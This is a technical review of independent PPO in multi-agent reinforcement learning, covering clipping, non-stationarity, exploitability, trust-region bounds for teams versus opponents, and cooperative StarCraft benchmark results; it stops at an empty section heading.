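# Independent PPO in competitive multi-agent games: what small policy updates stabilise and where they fail

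## Games, independent learners and the PPO update

Independent PPO (IPPO) trains several agents that act in a shared environment. Each agent learns from its own observations and rewards using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Researchers have applied IPPO to teams of cooperating game characters and to opponents in fighting games. It is easy to set up because any working single-agent program can be copied for each agent. However, the other agents are also learning, so the environment each agent has adapted to keeps changing.

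Concern about independent learning predates PPO. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trace it to Tan, who in 1993 compared independent agents with agents that shared information and found that sharing policies or experience generally helped. PPO was introduced in 2017 as a single-agent method with deliberately small updates. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran it independently for each member of a StarCraft team, and on several hard maps it beat methods that pool information during training. They suggested that clipping, which PPO uses to limit each update, reduces some forms of the changing-environment problem. But their learners were all teammates, and the enemy was the game's built-in AI, which does not learn. It is harder to say whether clipping also helps when the other learner is an opponent.

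### Policies, returns and advantages

A policy is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. In the systems discussed here, a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes those probabilities. The agent acts, receives a reward, sees what happens next and acts again. Its return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts as $0.99^{15}$, or about 0.86.

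The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the policy can expect from there on average. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than that average. Nobody knows the true values in a game of any size, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate them. PPO then builds its advantage estimates out of one-step surprises:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicts 0.2 for a position and the agent's next move wins the game, earning a reward of 1, the surprise $\delta_t$ is 0.8. The estimate $\hat{A}_t$ adds up the surprises that follow an action, $\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ is a second constant that shrinks the later ones further.

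### When the environment contains another learner

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful example. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. There is only one situation, so a policy is three probabilities. If the first player always plays paper, and the second plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, the first player averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. If the second player then learns to play scissors 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the first player averages −0.4, even though its policy and the rules have not changed.

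This is non-stationarity: the change in one agent's effective environment caused by other agents changing their policies. In games with many steps it affects what happens next as well as what a move pays. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the transition probabilities that agent $i$ experiences as

$$\mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

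where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. The rules of the game, $\mathcal{T}$, stay fixed. But agent $i$ only ever meets an average over what the others might do, weighted by their current policies, and that average moves whenever one of them learns. The convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms assume a fixed environment, so they lapse here, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add a second difficulty. An independent learner cannot always tell another agent's experiments from plain chance in the environment, and in some games that is enough to keep it from the best policy.

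### The clipped objective

The basic recipe for improving a policy is to play for a while, then raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest. Playing is expensive, so it is tempting to take many gradient steps on the same batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often led to "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy starts from the probability ratio, the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's probability of it:

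$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO maximises the average, over the batch, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$, and any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range.

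In this example, a sampled action had probability 0.5 under the old policy, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2 as long as the new probability stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows this action's term in the objective as its probability changes during the update, for advantages of +1 and −1.

| New probability | Ratio | Term, advantage +1 | Gradient | Term, advantage −1 | Gradient |
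|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 | upward | min(−0.7, −0.8) = −0.8 | none |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 | upward | −0.9 | downward |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | upward | −1.0 | downward |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 | upward | −1.1 | downward |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2 | none | min(−1.3, −1.2) = −1.3 | downward |

With a positive advantage, the gradient pushes the probability up until it reaches 0.6. Above that, the term stays at 1.2 and the gradient from this sample disappears. With a negative advantage, the gradient pushes the probability down and disappears below 0.4. The minimum is designed to remove the gradient on only one side for each sign of the advantage. If updates on other samples have lowered the probability of an action with positive advantage to 0.35, the gradient still pushes it back up, and if they have raised the probability of an action with negative advantage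 to 0.65, the gradient still pushes it down.

At the first gradient step on a batch, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping takes effect only on later steps over the same data, and even then the objective stops rewarding movement past 0.6 but does not prevent it.

The full objective usually also includes a penalty for the critic's prediction errors and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. The weight on that bonus, called the entropy coefficient, matters a great deal in competitive games.

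Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average score was −0.39; one very low task score pulled it below zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. Multi-agent work has often kept 0.2. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used it, as did *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). It is a sensible default, but the evidence for it came from single-agent tasks.

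### The independent training loop

With several agents, IPPO repeats four steps.

1. All agents act in the environment together, with their policies held fixed. Each records its own observations, actions and rewards, and the probability it gave to each action it took.
2. Each agent uses its own critic to compute advantages for its own actions.
3. Each agent takes several gradient steps on its own clipped objective, and updates its critic.
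4. All agents discard the data. The new policies become the old policies, and the loop starts again.

The agents must discard the data because the policies that generated it have since changed. In single-agent PPO, the only outdated policy is the agent's own, and the probability ratio partly corrects for it. In independent PPO, every other agent's policy has changed too, and the ratio does not correct for those changes. During step 3, each agent improves its play against the opponent policies that produced the batch, but in the next round it faces the updated ones.

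Papers disagree about how separate the agents must be to count as independent. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), a study of cooperative teams, each agent has its own policy network and critic. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one policy network and one critic for the whole team, and still called the method independent. The 2020 cooperative benchmark tuned IPPO with separate and with shared networks, and used the same name for both. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies IPPO as a form of centralised training when the agents share networks.

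Sharing is also common in competitive work, where it is used with self-play, which means training an agent against copies of itself. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) train one network to play both sides of a two-player game and include the player's identity in the observation. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses the same arrangement.

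IPPO can use one shared network or two separate ones, as long as each agent's ratio, advantage and reward come from its own side of the game, but the two designs are different experiments. With a shared network, a gradient step that improves play in the first seat also changes the weights used in the second seat, so the opponent changes even before it is updated on its own data. Separate networks affect each other only through the game, and one can become much weaker than the other.

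Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses the same policy update as independent PPO (IPPO), but its critic sees global information during training, while IPPO's critic sees only local information (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*). Agents do not need the critic once training ends, so MAPPO agents still act on local observations alone. In the football tasks that Yu and colleagues used, each player's observation already describes the whole state of play, so the two methods are the same. Yu and colleagues define both methods for teams that share a single reward. Opponents in a competitive game have separate rewards, so results from those teams do not necessarily apply to them.

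### Equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. For example, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is to always choose paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. The only Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, which gives each an expected return of 0. During training, each agent updates its policy to increase its own return against the opponent it has just played. These updates are not designed to find the equilibrium, so the two policies may circle it without settling on it.

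Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short. It is what a best-responding opponent wins on average against the policy in a two-player zero-sum game, relative to equilibrium play. For a pair of policies, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as half the gap between two numbers:

$$\text{exploitability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(B - W)$$

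$B$ is what the first player would earn on average if it switched to a best response while the second player's policy stayed fixed. $W$ is what the first player would earn on average if it kept its policy and the second player switched to a best response.

If both players always choose rock, the first player can earn 1 by switching to paper. If only the second player switches to paper, the first earns −1. Exploitability is therefore ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1, the highest possible value in rock-paper-scissors. If both players use the uniform policy, every reply earns 0, so exploitability is 0. A policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼ loses an average of ½ − ¼ = ¼ per round to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.25.

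Published exploitability figures are not always directly comparable, because papers use different measures. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for this research, reports NashConv, the sum of both players' gains from switching to a best response. *StratFormer* (2026) halves NashConv to get exploitability per player. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games such as Street Fighter, uses the win rate of an opponent trained to beat the policy. On that scale, a perfect policy in an evenly matched game without draws would score about 0.5 rather than 0.

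A policy can have a high win rate against one opponent and still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, always-paper wins every round against always-rock but has an exploitability of 1. The uniform policy wins only a third of its rounds against always-rock, with the rest split evenly between draws and losses, yet no opponent can exploit it. Win rate depends on the opponent, whereas exploitability measures the worst case over all opponents. Chains of wins don't establish low exploitability either, because policy A can beat B and B can beat C while A loses to C.

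*FightLadder* reports that a PPO agent trained against the scripted characters of Street Fighter reached a win rate close to 1 against each of them. The paper cautions that hard-coded opponents limit what can be learned from such a score.

An agent's win rate against an opponent that is also learning is not a reliable measure of its skill. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two PPO agents trained against each other, and one agent's win rate against a randomly moving opponent rose and then collapsed. Its win rate against its training partner did not reveal this collapse. Two agents that get worse together can each keep winning about the same share of their games.

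Exploitability is hard to measure because it requires finding the best response. Rudolph and colleagues compute it exactly for five games with millions of distinct decision situations, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. For a game as large as Street Fighter, researchers have to train an attacker and see how well it does. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability. An attacker that wins has found a real weakness, but one that fails may not have been good enough to find one.

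## How small policy updates limit the change each agent sees

In each round of IPPO, every agent improves its play against opponents whose policies are about to change. If those policies change only a little, most of what the agent has just learned should still apply. A short calculation supports this for both teammates and opponents. Researchers have proved the stronger claim that small updates let every agent's return rise, but only for agents that share a reward.

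### From the opponent's policy to the agent's value

Suppose an agent keeps its own policy fixed while its opponent updates from $\pi_j$ to $\pi_j'$. As before, the agent's transition probabilities $\mathcal{T}_i$ are the game's own, $\mathcal{T}$, averaged over the opponent's action $a_j$. The same averaging gives the agent's expected reward for each of its actions:

$$r_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\, r(s, a_i, a_j)$$

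Total variation distance measures how much the opponent's policy has changed. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of each action. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the second player went from 60% rock and 20% scissors to 20% rock and 60% scissors. It shifted 0.4 of its probability from rock to scissors, so the distance is 0.4.

If the opponent moves by at most $\delta$ in every state, the agent's transition probabilities also move by at most $\delta$:

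$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|\mathcal{T}_i' - \mathcal{T}_i\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a_j} \big|\pi_j' - \pi_j\big| \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a_j} \big|\pi_j' - \pi_j\big| \;\le\; \delta$$

The inner sum over next states is 1 because it adds the probabilities of every possible next state. Averaging over the opponent's actions therefore cannot magnify a change in its policy, though it can hide one, for instance when two of those actions lead to the same position. Similarly, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward for any action changes by at most $\delta$.

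The agent's value $V$ combines both effects. With $P$ standing for the average over next states under the agent's fixed policy, and primes marking quantities after the opponent's update,

$$V' - V = (r' - r) + \gamma (P' - P)V + \gamma P'(V' - V)$$

The reward term is at most $\delta$. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the transition term is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is at most $\gamma$ times the largest value change in any state, $D$. Therefore

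$$D \le \delta + \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad D \le \frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square comes from the length of the game. Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ future steps count towards the return. A changed opponent can affect the reward at each of these steps, and can also move the game into a different position, which affects every later step.

If each of the other $N-1$ agents changes its policy by at most $\delta$, their joint policy changes by at most $(N-1)\delta$.

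Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* using KL divergence, a non-symmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the other agents' combined policy changes by a KL divergence of at most $\kappa$, the agent's transition probabilities shift by at most $2\ln 2\,\sqrt{\kappa}$ in total variation. A KL divergence of 0.02 allows a shift of up to about 0.2.

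### What the bound is worth in numbers

If every probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, no action's probability changes by more than 20% of its old value. The absolute changes then sum to at most 0.2, so δ, which is half that sum, is at most 0.1. In general, ratios within $1 \pm \varepsilon$ give $\delta \le \varepsilon/2$. This bound holds only if the ratios stay in that range for every action in every state. PPO's objective only stops rewarding movement beyond the range, and ratios well outside it have occurred in experiments.

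In a one-step game, $\gamma$ is 0 and the agent's value changes by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a useful limit. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $0.1/0.01 = 10$. Values in such a game lie between 0 and 10, so the bound excludes no possible change. A finer calculation, which tracks the chance that the old and new opponents have not yet acted differently, lowers the bound to about 5.3, still more than half the range. At this $\gamma$, the simple bound would fall to 1 only if $\delta$ were 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.02, a tenth of the usual setting. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, the simple bound at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is 1,000, though values only range from 0 to 100.

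So for long games, the formula is useful only for seeing how the worst-case change in the agent's value scales. Halving the opponent's step halves that change, and longer horizons can make the same step much more disruptive.

The bound also applies to only one update, because each new round computes ratios relative to the latest policy. Clipping therefore limits how fast the opponent's policy changes, but not how much it changes in total. Six increases of 20% multiply a probability by almost three, which is enough to raise the probability of playing scissors from 20% to nearly 60%.

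In *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games*, Kim, Lan and Montreuil (2026) study this cumulative drift by comparing clipping with an update that subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the old policy. If the penalty's weight grows on a set schedule, the total KL divergence across all updates stays below a fixed bound, however long training runs. They prove that clipping provides no such bound on iterations where the clip does not take effect. However, their bound applies to an idealised update and not quite to the one they ran.

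The experiments by Kim and colleagues do not settle how much this matters. Two learning agents expanded linked infrastructure networks, such as hydrogen stations and the plants that supply them. Each agent had its own reward, but both gained from the same customers. On networks with 300 sites, when each agent could see the relevant parts of the other's network, the KL version succeeded in 9 of 10 runs and the PPO version in 3. When each agent saw only its own network, the KL version succeeded in 5 runs and IPPO in 8. Kim and colleagues leave a version with competing operators for future work.

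*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026), which studies adversarial play, measures drift differently. It sums the distance between the opponent's policies and one fixed minimax policy over all of training. This minimax policy is the mixture of the opponent's own past policies that would keep the learner's best return as low as possible. An opponent that moves back and forth in small steps can still build up a large total.

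### A theorem for teams

The drift bound limits how wrong an agent's estimates can become, but it does not show that any agent improves. An older theorem, the basis of PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), does show this for a single agent. Under this theorem, a new policy's true return is at least the return predicted from old data, minus a penalty proportional to the square of the policy change. For a small enough step, the predicted gain outweighs the penalty. The "trust region" is the neighbourhood of the old policy in which the prediction is reliable.

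The proof assumes that the environment stays the same during the update. It still holds for a team if we treat the whole team as a single agent, whose probability ratio is the product of its members' ratios. IPPO and MAPPO instead clip each agent's ratio separately, so the theorem does not cover them. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) tried to extend the theory to these methods in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*.

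The first step is to split the change in an agent's transitions into a part due to its own update and a part due to everyone else's. Splitting the second part one agent at a time then gives a sum with one term per agent. Suppose two agents each raise their probability of pressing a button from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance that both press it rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The first agent's change adds 0.05, and the second's adds another 0.06. The split is exact, although the size of each part depends on the order in which the agents change.

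From this Sun and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement in agent $k$'s return, $J$, when all $N$ agents update at once:

$$J(\pi_k') - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_k(\pi_j') - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right\}$$

The surrogate term $U_k(\pi_j')$ estimates from old data how much agent $j$'s update helps agent $k$. It subtracts 1 from agent $j$'s probability ratio, multiplies the result by the advantage, and takes the average. The constant $\xi$ is the largest possible size of an advantage, and $\alpha$ is the sum of the average total variation distances of all the agents' updates. Every agent's update therefore appears in agent $k$'s bound, both as a possible gain and as part of the penalty.

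The penalty depends on $N$ both directly and through $\alpha$, which is a sum over agents, so it grows with $N^2$ if every agent keeps taking steps of the same size. Sun and colleagues recommend capping the total $\alpha$ and allowing each agent $1/N$ of it, which means shrinking $\varepsilon$ as agents are added. For StarCraft teams of 10 and 27, they suggest values such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. They also warn against making $\varepsilon$ too small, because at 0.01, teams of 5 and 8 changed too little per update to improve effectively. When they held $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the measured total distance rose almost in proportion to the number of agents. All the learners in these tests were teammates facing the game's scripted AI. In a two-player game $N$ is only 2, so the advice makes little difference.

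The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- All agents share one reward, which depends only on the state of the game.
- Each agent acts on a local state of its own. Sun and colleagues handle hidden information only in their experiments, by giving the policy networks a memory.
- Advantages never exceed $\xi$ in size, whatever the other agents do.
- Some mechanism limits all the updates together. Sun and colleagues use centralised training with one shared policy network.
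- The agents' advantages come from a game that changes partway through the update. The term for the third agent, for example, assumes that the first two have already changed. Real training has one batch, collected before anyone changed, so its estimates are biased.

The size of the penalty is also a problem. In TRPO it depends on the square of the step, so it shrinks faster than the predicted gain as steps get smaller, but here it is proportional to $\alpha$ itself. The surrogate terms together can never exceed $2\xi\alpha$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ with two agents, the penalty is at least 18 times the largest possible gain, whatever the step size. As stated, the inequality can never be used to guarantee an improvement at commonly used discount factors. The proof seems to be looser than necessary because it replaces a factor that shrinks with the policy change by the constant $\xi$. Keeping that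 factor would make the penalty depend on the square of the step again. The theorem is good evidence that the quantity to limit is the team's total movement, though it only weakly supports the safety of any particular $\varepsilon$.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to opponents

Sun and colleagues prove their theorem for teams. The argument here is an inference from it, not a result of theirs.

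In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's return can rise only if the other's falls, so no limit on step size can guarantee that both improve. A teammate chooses its update to raise the shared return, so its surrogate term in the theorem's bound for agent $k$ tends to be positive. The term tends to be negative for an opponent, which chooses its update to raise its own return. Such a bound could still limit how much a player loses in one round, but it no longer guarantees a gain.

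Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and player 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each then shifts 0.04 of probability from its worst move to its best, which keeps every ratio of new to old probability between 0.8 and 1.2. In the last row, included for comparison, player 2 shares player 1's reward, so it shifts 0.04 from scissors to rock.

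| Who updates | Player 1's average return |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1600 |
| Player 1 only | 0.1920 |
| Both, as opponents | 0.1552 |
| Both, as teammates | 0.2288 |

When the players are opponents, each makes a policy change that would have raised its return by 0.032 if the other's policy had stayed fixed. After both changes, player 1 is slightly worse off and player 2 slightly better off. With steps half as large, player 1's return is 0.1588, which is a smaller drop. When the players are teammates, their two gains add up.

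Wen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization*, give a bound that does not assume a shared reward:

$$J_i' - J_i \;\ge\; g_i - 4\gamma\xi_i\left(\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\right)^2, \qquad m = 1 - (1-x)(1-y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the largest total variation distances moved by the agent and by the others, $m$ combines the two, and $\xi_i$ is the size of the agent's largest advantage. This penalty is quadratic in $m$, so if both sides move by 0.1, it is about 3.6 times as large as if only one moved. The obstacle is $g_i$, agent $i$'s expected advantage when everyone plays their new policies. An agent that knows only its own update cannot calculate $g_i$, which may be negative against an opponent.

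Their algorithm therefore uses the other agents' policies during training. Each agent first computes an ordinary trust-region step. The algorithm then builds a small game in which every agent chooses between its old policy and its new one, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game, and has each agent respond to that equilibrium. Wen and colleagues report that it outperformed independent PPO learners in tests that included zero-sum Atari games. But an equilibrium of the small game may not improve every agent's outcome. In the rock-paper-scissors example, both players do best by taking their steps, but player 1 still loses 0.0048.

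In *Competitive Policy Optimization*, Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020) show that in zero-sum games, a return predicted from old data stays close to the true return as long as the two players' combined policy change is small. They use a trust region to limit that change and look for an equilibrium of the predicted return inside it, so that each player's step takes the other's likely step into account. In a simple soccer game where both players were learning during training, the resulting agent beat one trained with ordinary trust-region steps in 85% of matches.

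Independent learners also have convergence guarantees in zero-sum games, but these require more than small steps. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two such learners approach an equilibrium if their learning rates follow a two-timescale rule, with one player learning much more slowly than the other, and show that this rule is necessary for their result. Their proof is for a plain policy gradient method, not PPO, and it does not cover the usual IPPO setup, in which both players have the same learning rate and the same $\varepsilon$.

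Improvement can also be guaranteed in some games that aren't fully cooperative. In a potential game, a single function rises whenever any one agent gains by changing its policy. *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games* (2024) shows that independent updates with a KL penalty raise this function if the step size is divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, which allows larger steps than dividing by $N$. Rock-paper-scissors has no such function. If the players take turns switching to the move that beats their opponent's, each switch benefits the player who makes it, but both players eventually return to their earlier moves. The function would have to rise with every switch and still return to its earlier value, which is impossible.

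### Dividing the budget and taking turns

Other work keeps a joint limit but does not divide it equally among agents. Li and colleagues show that one constraint on the KL divergence of the whole group's policy is enough to control the average change that the agents face. If two of three agents affect each other and the third affects neither, an equal split of this limit needlessly restricts the third and lets the other two change too much. Li and colleagues' method, trust-region decomposition, trains an extra network to estimate how individual changes combine, and adjusts each agent's limit to match.

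The method assumes that no two agents have conflicting interests, and it maximises the sum of all agents' values. In a zero-sum game that sum is always zero, so there would be nothing to maximise. A better division of the budget could still slow the change each player faces, but finding it would require a different objective.

*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) also divides a fixed total KL budget unevenly. Its two variants improved final performance by 22.5% and 25.2% over the equal-limit method they build on, in tasks where learning agents had to coordinate. The variant with the larger gain also had a 39% higher standard deviation.

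*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced that equal-limit method, called HATRPO, and a clipped version called HAPPO. In both, agents update one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the changes already made.

Kuba and colleagues motivate this with a game in which two teammates each choose a number and share the product as their reward. Their numbers average −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. The first agent can improve the reward by raising its number, because its partner's is positive, and the second can improve it by lowering its number, because its partner's is negative. The trust region in their example lets each average move by up to 1. If both agents move at once, they reach 0.75 and −0.75, and the average reward falls to −0.5625. If the second agent instead updates after the first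 has reached 0.75, it raises its number to 1.25, and the average reward is 0.9375.

Smaller steps would also have avoided the fall, because the simultaneous update would have raised the reward if each average had moved by less than 0.5. With a shared reward, a small enough step usually removes the problem when the agents' separate improvements clash.

When teammates update one at a time, each can keep the shared return unchanged by not updating, so each update either raises the return or leaves it the same. Kuba and colleagues prove that the return never falls under the idealised version of this procedure, and that the policies it approaches are Nash equilibria of the team's game.

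In the practical version, each agent accounts for earlier changes without collecting new data by multiplying its advantages by the ratios of all the agents that updated before it. Le and Ta (2026) show in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* that the variance of the result can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Even ratios of 1.2, inside the usual clipping range, multiply to about 18 by the time the last of 17 agents updates. In a simulated humanoid controlled by 17 agents, they measured variances as high as a million. They propose clipping the combined correction as well, and prove that the resulting method converges to approximate equilibria, again for agents with a shared reward.

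Taking turns loses its main advantage against an opponent, because any gain for the second player lowers the first player's return. In the rock-paper-scissors example, player 1 would update first and raise its return to 0.192. Player 2 would then make the same shift towards scissors as before, and player 1's return would drop to 0.1552, the same as after simultaneous updates.

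## What clipping did in cooperative benchmarks

Most of the experimental evidence on clipping with several learners comes from three studies of cooperative teams. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping, Yu and colleagues varied its strength, and Sun and colleagues measured how far policies moved under it. Teammates learned together from a shared reward, and any enemies followed a fixed program. Teams generally did worse when the limits on policy updates were looser. The usual explanation is that agents struggle to learn alongside teammates whose policies change quickly. But clipping also helps an agent that learns alone, and none of the three studies separated that benefit from the benefit of having teammates change more slowly.

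### Removing the clip

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle against the game's built-in AI. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO on 16 of its maps at the hardest difficulty setting. On six maps, they also compared IPPO with and without two kinds of clipping. Policy clipping is PPO's usual limit on the probability ratio. Value clipping applies the same idea to the critic, so that moving a prediction more than ε from its old value no longer lowers the loss.

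The agents did poorly on all six maps without either kind of clipping. Policy clipping was essential to good results. Adding value clipping made little difference on some maps but helped on others, including corridor, where six units face 24, and MMM2, a battle between mixed armies.

The unclipped version still performed worse than IPPO when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues lowered its learning rate to test whether clipping helped only by slowing learning. A lower learning rate shrinks every gradient step, so it slows useful and harmful changes alike, whereas clipping removes the gradient only from samples whose probabilities have already moved a long way.

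The published settings make this result harder to explain. On corridor, eight copies of the game ran for 128 steps with six units each, which gives 6,144 samples per batch. The agents went through each batch once, in mini-batches of 3,072, so they took only two gradient steps before collecting new data. Clipping never affects the first step, so it could act only on the second, and the paper does not report how often it did. The clipped version clearly worked much better, but it is unclear whether it did so by preventing large policy changes.

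### Clipping range, epochs and mini-batches

Yu and colleagues tested MAPPO and IPPO on four benchmarks:

- StarCraft battles against the built-in AI.
- Football drills against scripted players.
- Simple navigation and communication tasks in a two-dimensional "particle world".
- Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own.

They then varied individual settings in MAPPO only, to find out which ones mattered. Similar effects are likely in IPPO, but its local critic may respond differently.

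On StarCraft, Yu and colleagues compared clipping ranges (ε) from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.05, teams learned more slowly on several maps, but training was steadier and final performance was consistently high. Ranges of 0.2 and above often led to worse final results. They therefore recommend keeping ε below 0.2, although their own best settings use 0.2 on 19 of the 22 StarCraft maps listed and 0.05 on the other three. They used the same ε for policy and value clipping, so the test does not show which of the two caused the differences.

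An epoch is one pass over the whole batch. Single-agent PPO often makes tens of passes and splits the batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches, with one gradient step for each. This worked badly for StarCraft teams. Training for 15 epochs consistently led to worse policies than 5 or 10, especially on MMM2 and corridor. With four mini-batches, the teams failed on every map tested, while undivided batches gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. In the particle world, 15 epochs did no harm on two easy tasks and sped up learning, but fewer epochs and undivided batches worked better on the hardest task.

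Yu and colleagues suggest that fewer epochs help because teammates then change less between batches. Splitting a batch into mini-batches adds gradient steps, but it may also hurt because each step uses less data and is noisier. In a separate test, batches below a certain size gave poor results in nearly every case, so noise probably causes some of the harm from splitting.

Some settings that do not limit the policy also mattered a great deal. One was value normalisation, which uses a running average and standard deviation to rescale the returns that the critic predicts, so that their scale stays steady as the team improves. In a particle-world task where returns ranged from below −200 to 0, good performance depended on it. On several StarCraft maps it raised final win rates or made runs more consistent, and it never hurt. Comparing two PPO implementations therefore does not isolate the effect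 of clipping if they also differ in value normalisation.

In nearly all these tests, the team shared one policy network and one critic. When Yu and colleagues gave each MAPPO agent its own networks, win rates fell on all ten StarCraft maps they tried, including from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2 and from 100% to 82.2% on corridor. A shared network has several times as much data because it learns from every unit's experience. The benchmark win rates are therefore a poor guide to how agents with separate networks would do, whether they are teammates or opponents.

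### Clipping and team size

To see how clipping affected the policies themselves, Sun and colleagues ran 100 epochs on one batch in the first round of training and measured the total variation distance between the old and new policies. The average distances were all below 0.2 with clipping at ε = 0.1, but were spread almost evenly from 0 to 0.8 without it.

They then trained IPPO on StarCraft maps with different clipping ranges (ε). They left out value clipping, so only the limit on policy updates varied. An ε of 0.1 gave the highest returns on all four maps they compared. With ε at 0.5 or 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially for teams of 10 and 27. Even with ε fixed at 0.1, the team's total distance early in training rose from less than 0.3 on the maps with the fewest agents to more than 0.5 on those with the most.

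These results fit the idea behind the improvement theorem for teams, that improvement depends on the total change in the agents' policies. But maps with more units also differ in other ways, including difficulty. A small ε is also not always necessary for a large team. Yu and colleagues used ε = 0.2 on 27m vs 30m, where 27 marines fight 30, and MAPPO won 93.8% of its games.

Clipping the product of all the agents' ratios limits their total movement directly. Sun and colleagues compared this joint clipping with IPPO's separate clipping of each agent's ratio. Joint clipping did consistently better on the maps with 10 and 27 agents at an ε of 0.1, and its lead was larger at 0.5.

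However, the same ε is usually a tighter limit when it applies to the product of the agents' ratios. If ten agents each raise the probability of their chosen action by 1%, each ratio is 1.01, but the product is about 1.105, which exceeds the limit when ε is 0.1. With 27 agents, the product is about 1.31. Joint clipping may have performed better only because it kept the team's policy changes smaller. It would be fairer to choose ε separately for each method so that the team's total variation distance was the same.

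### Local and centralised critics

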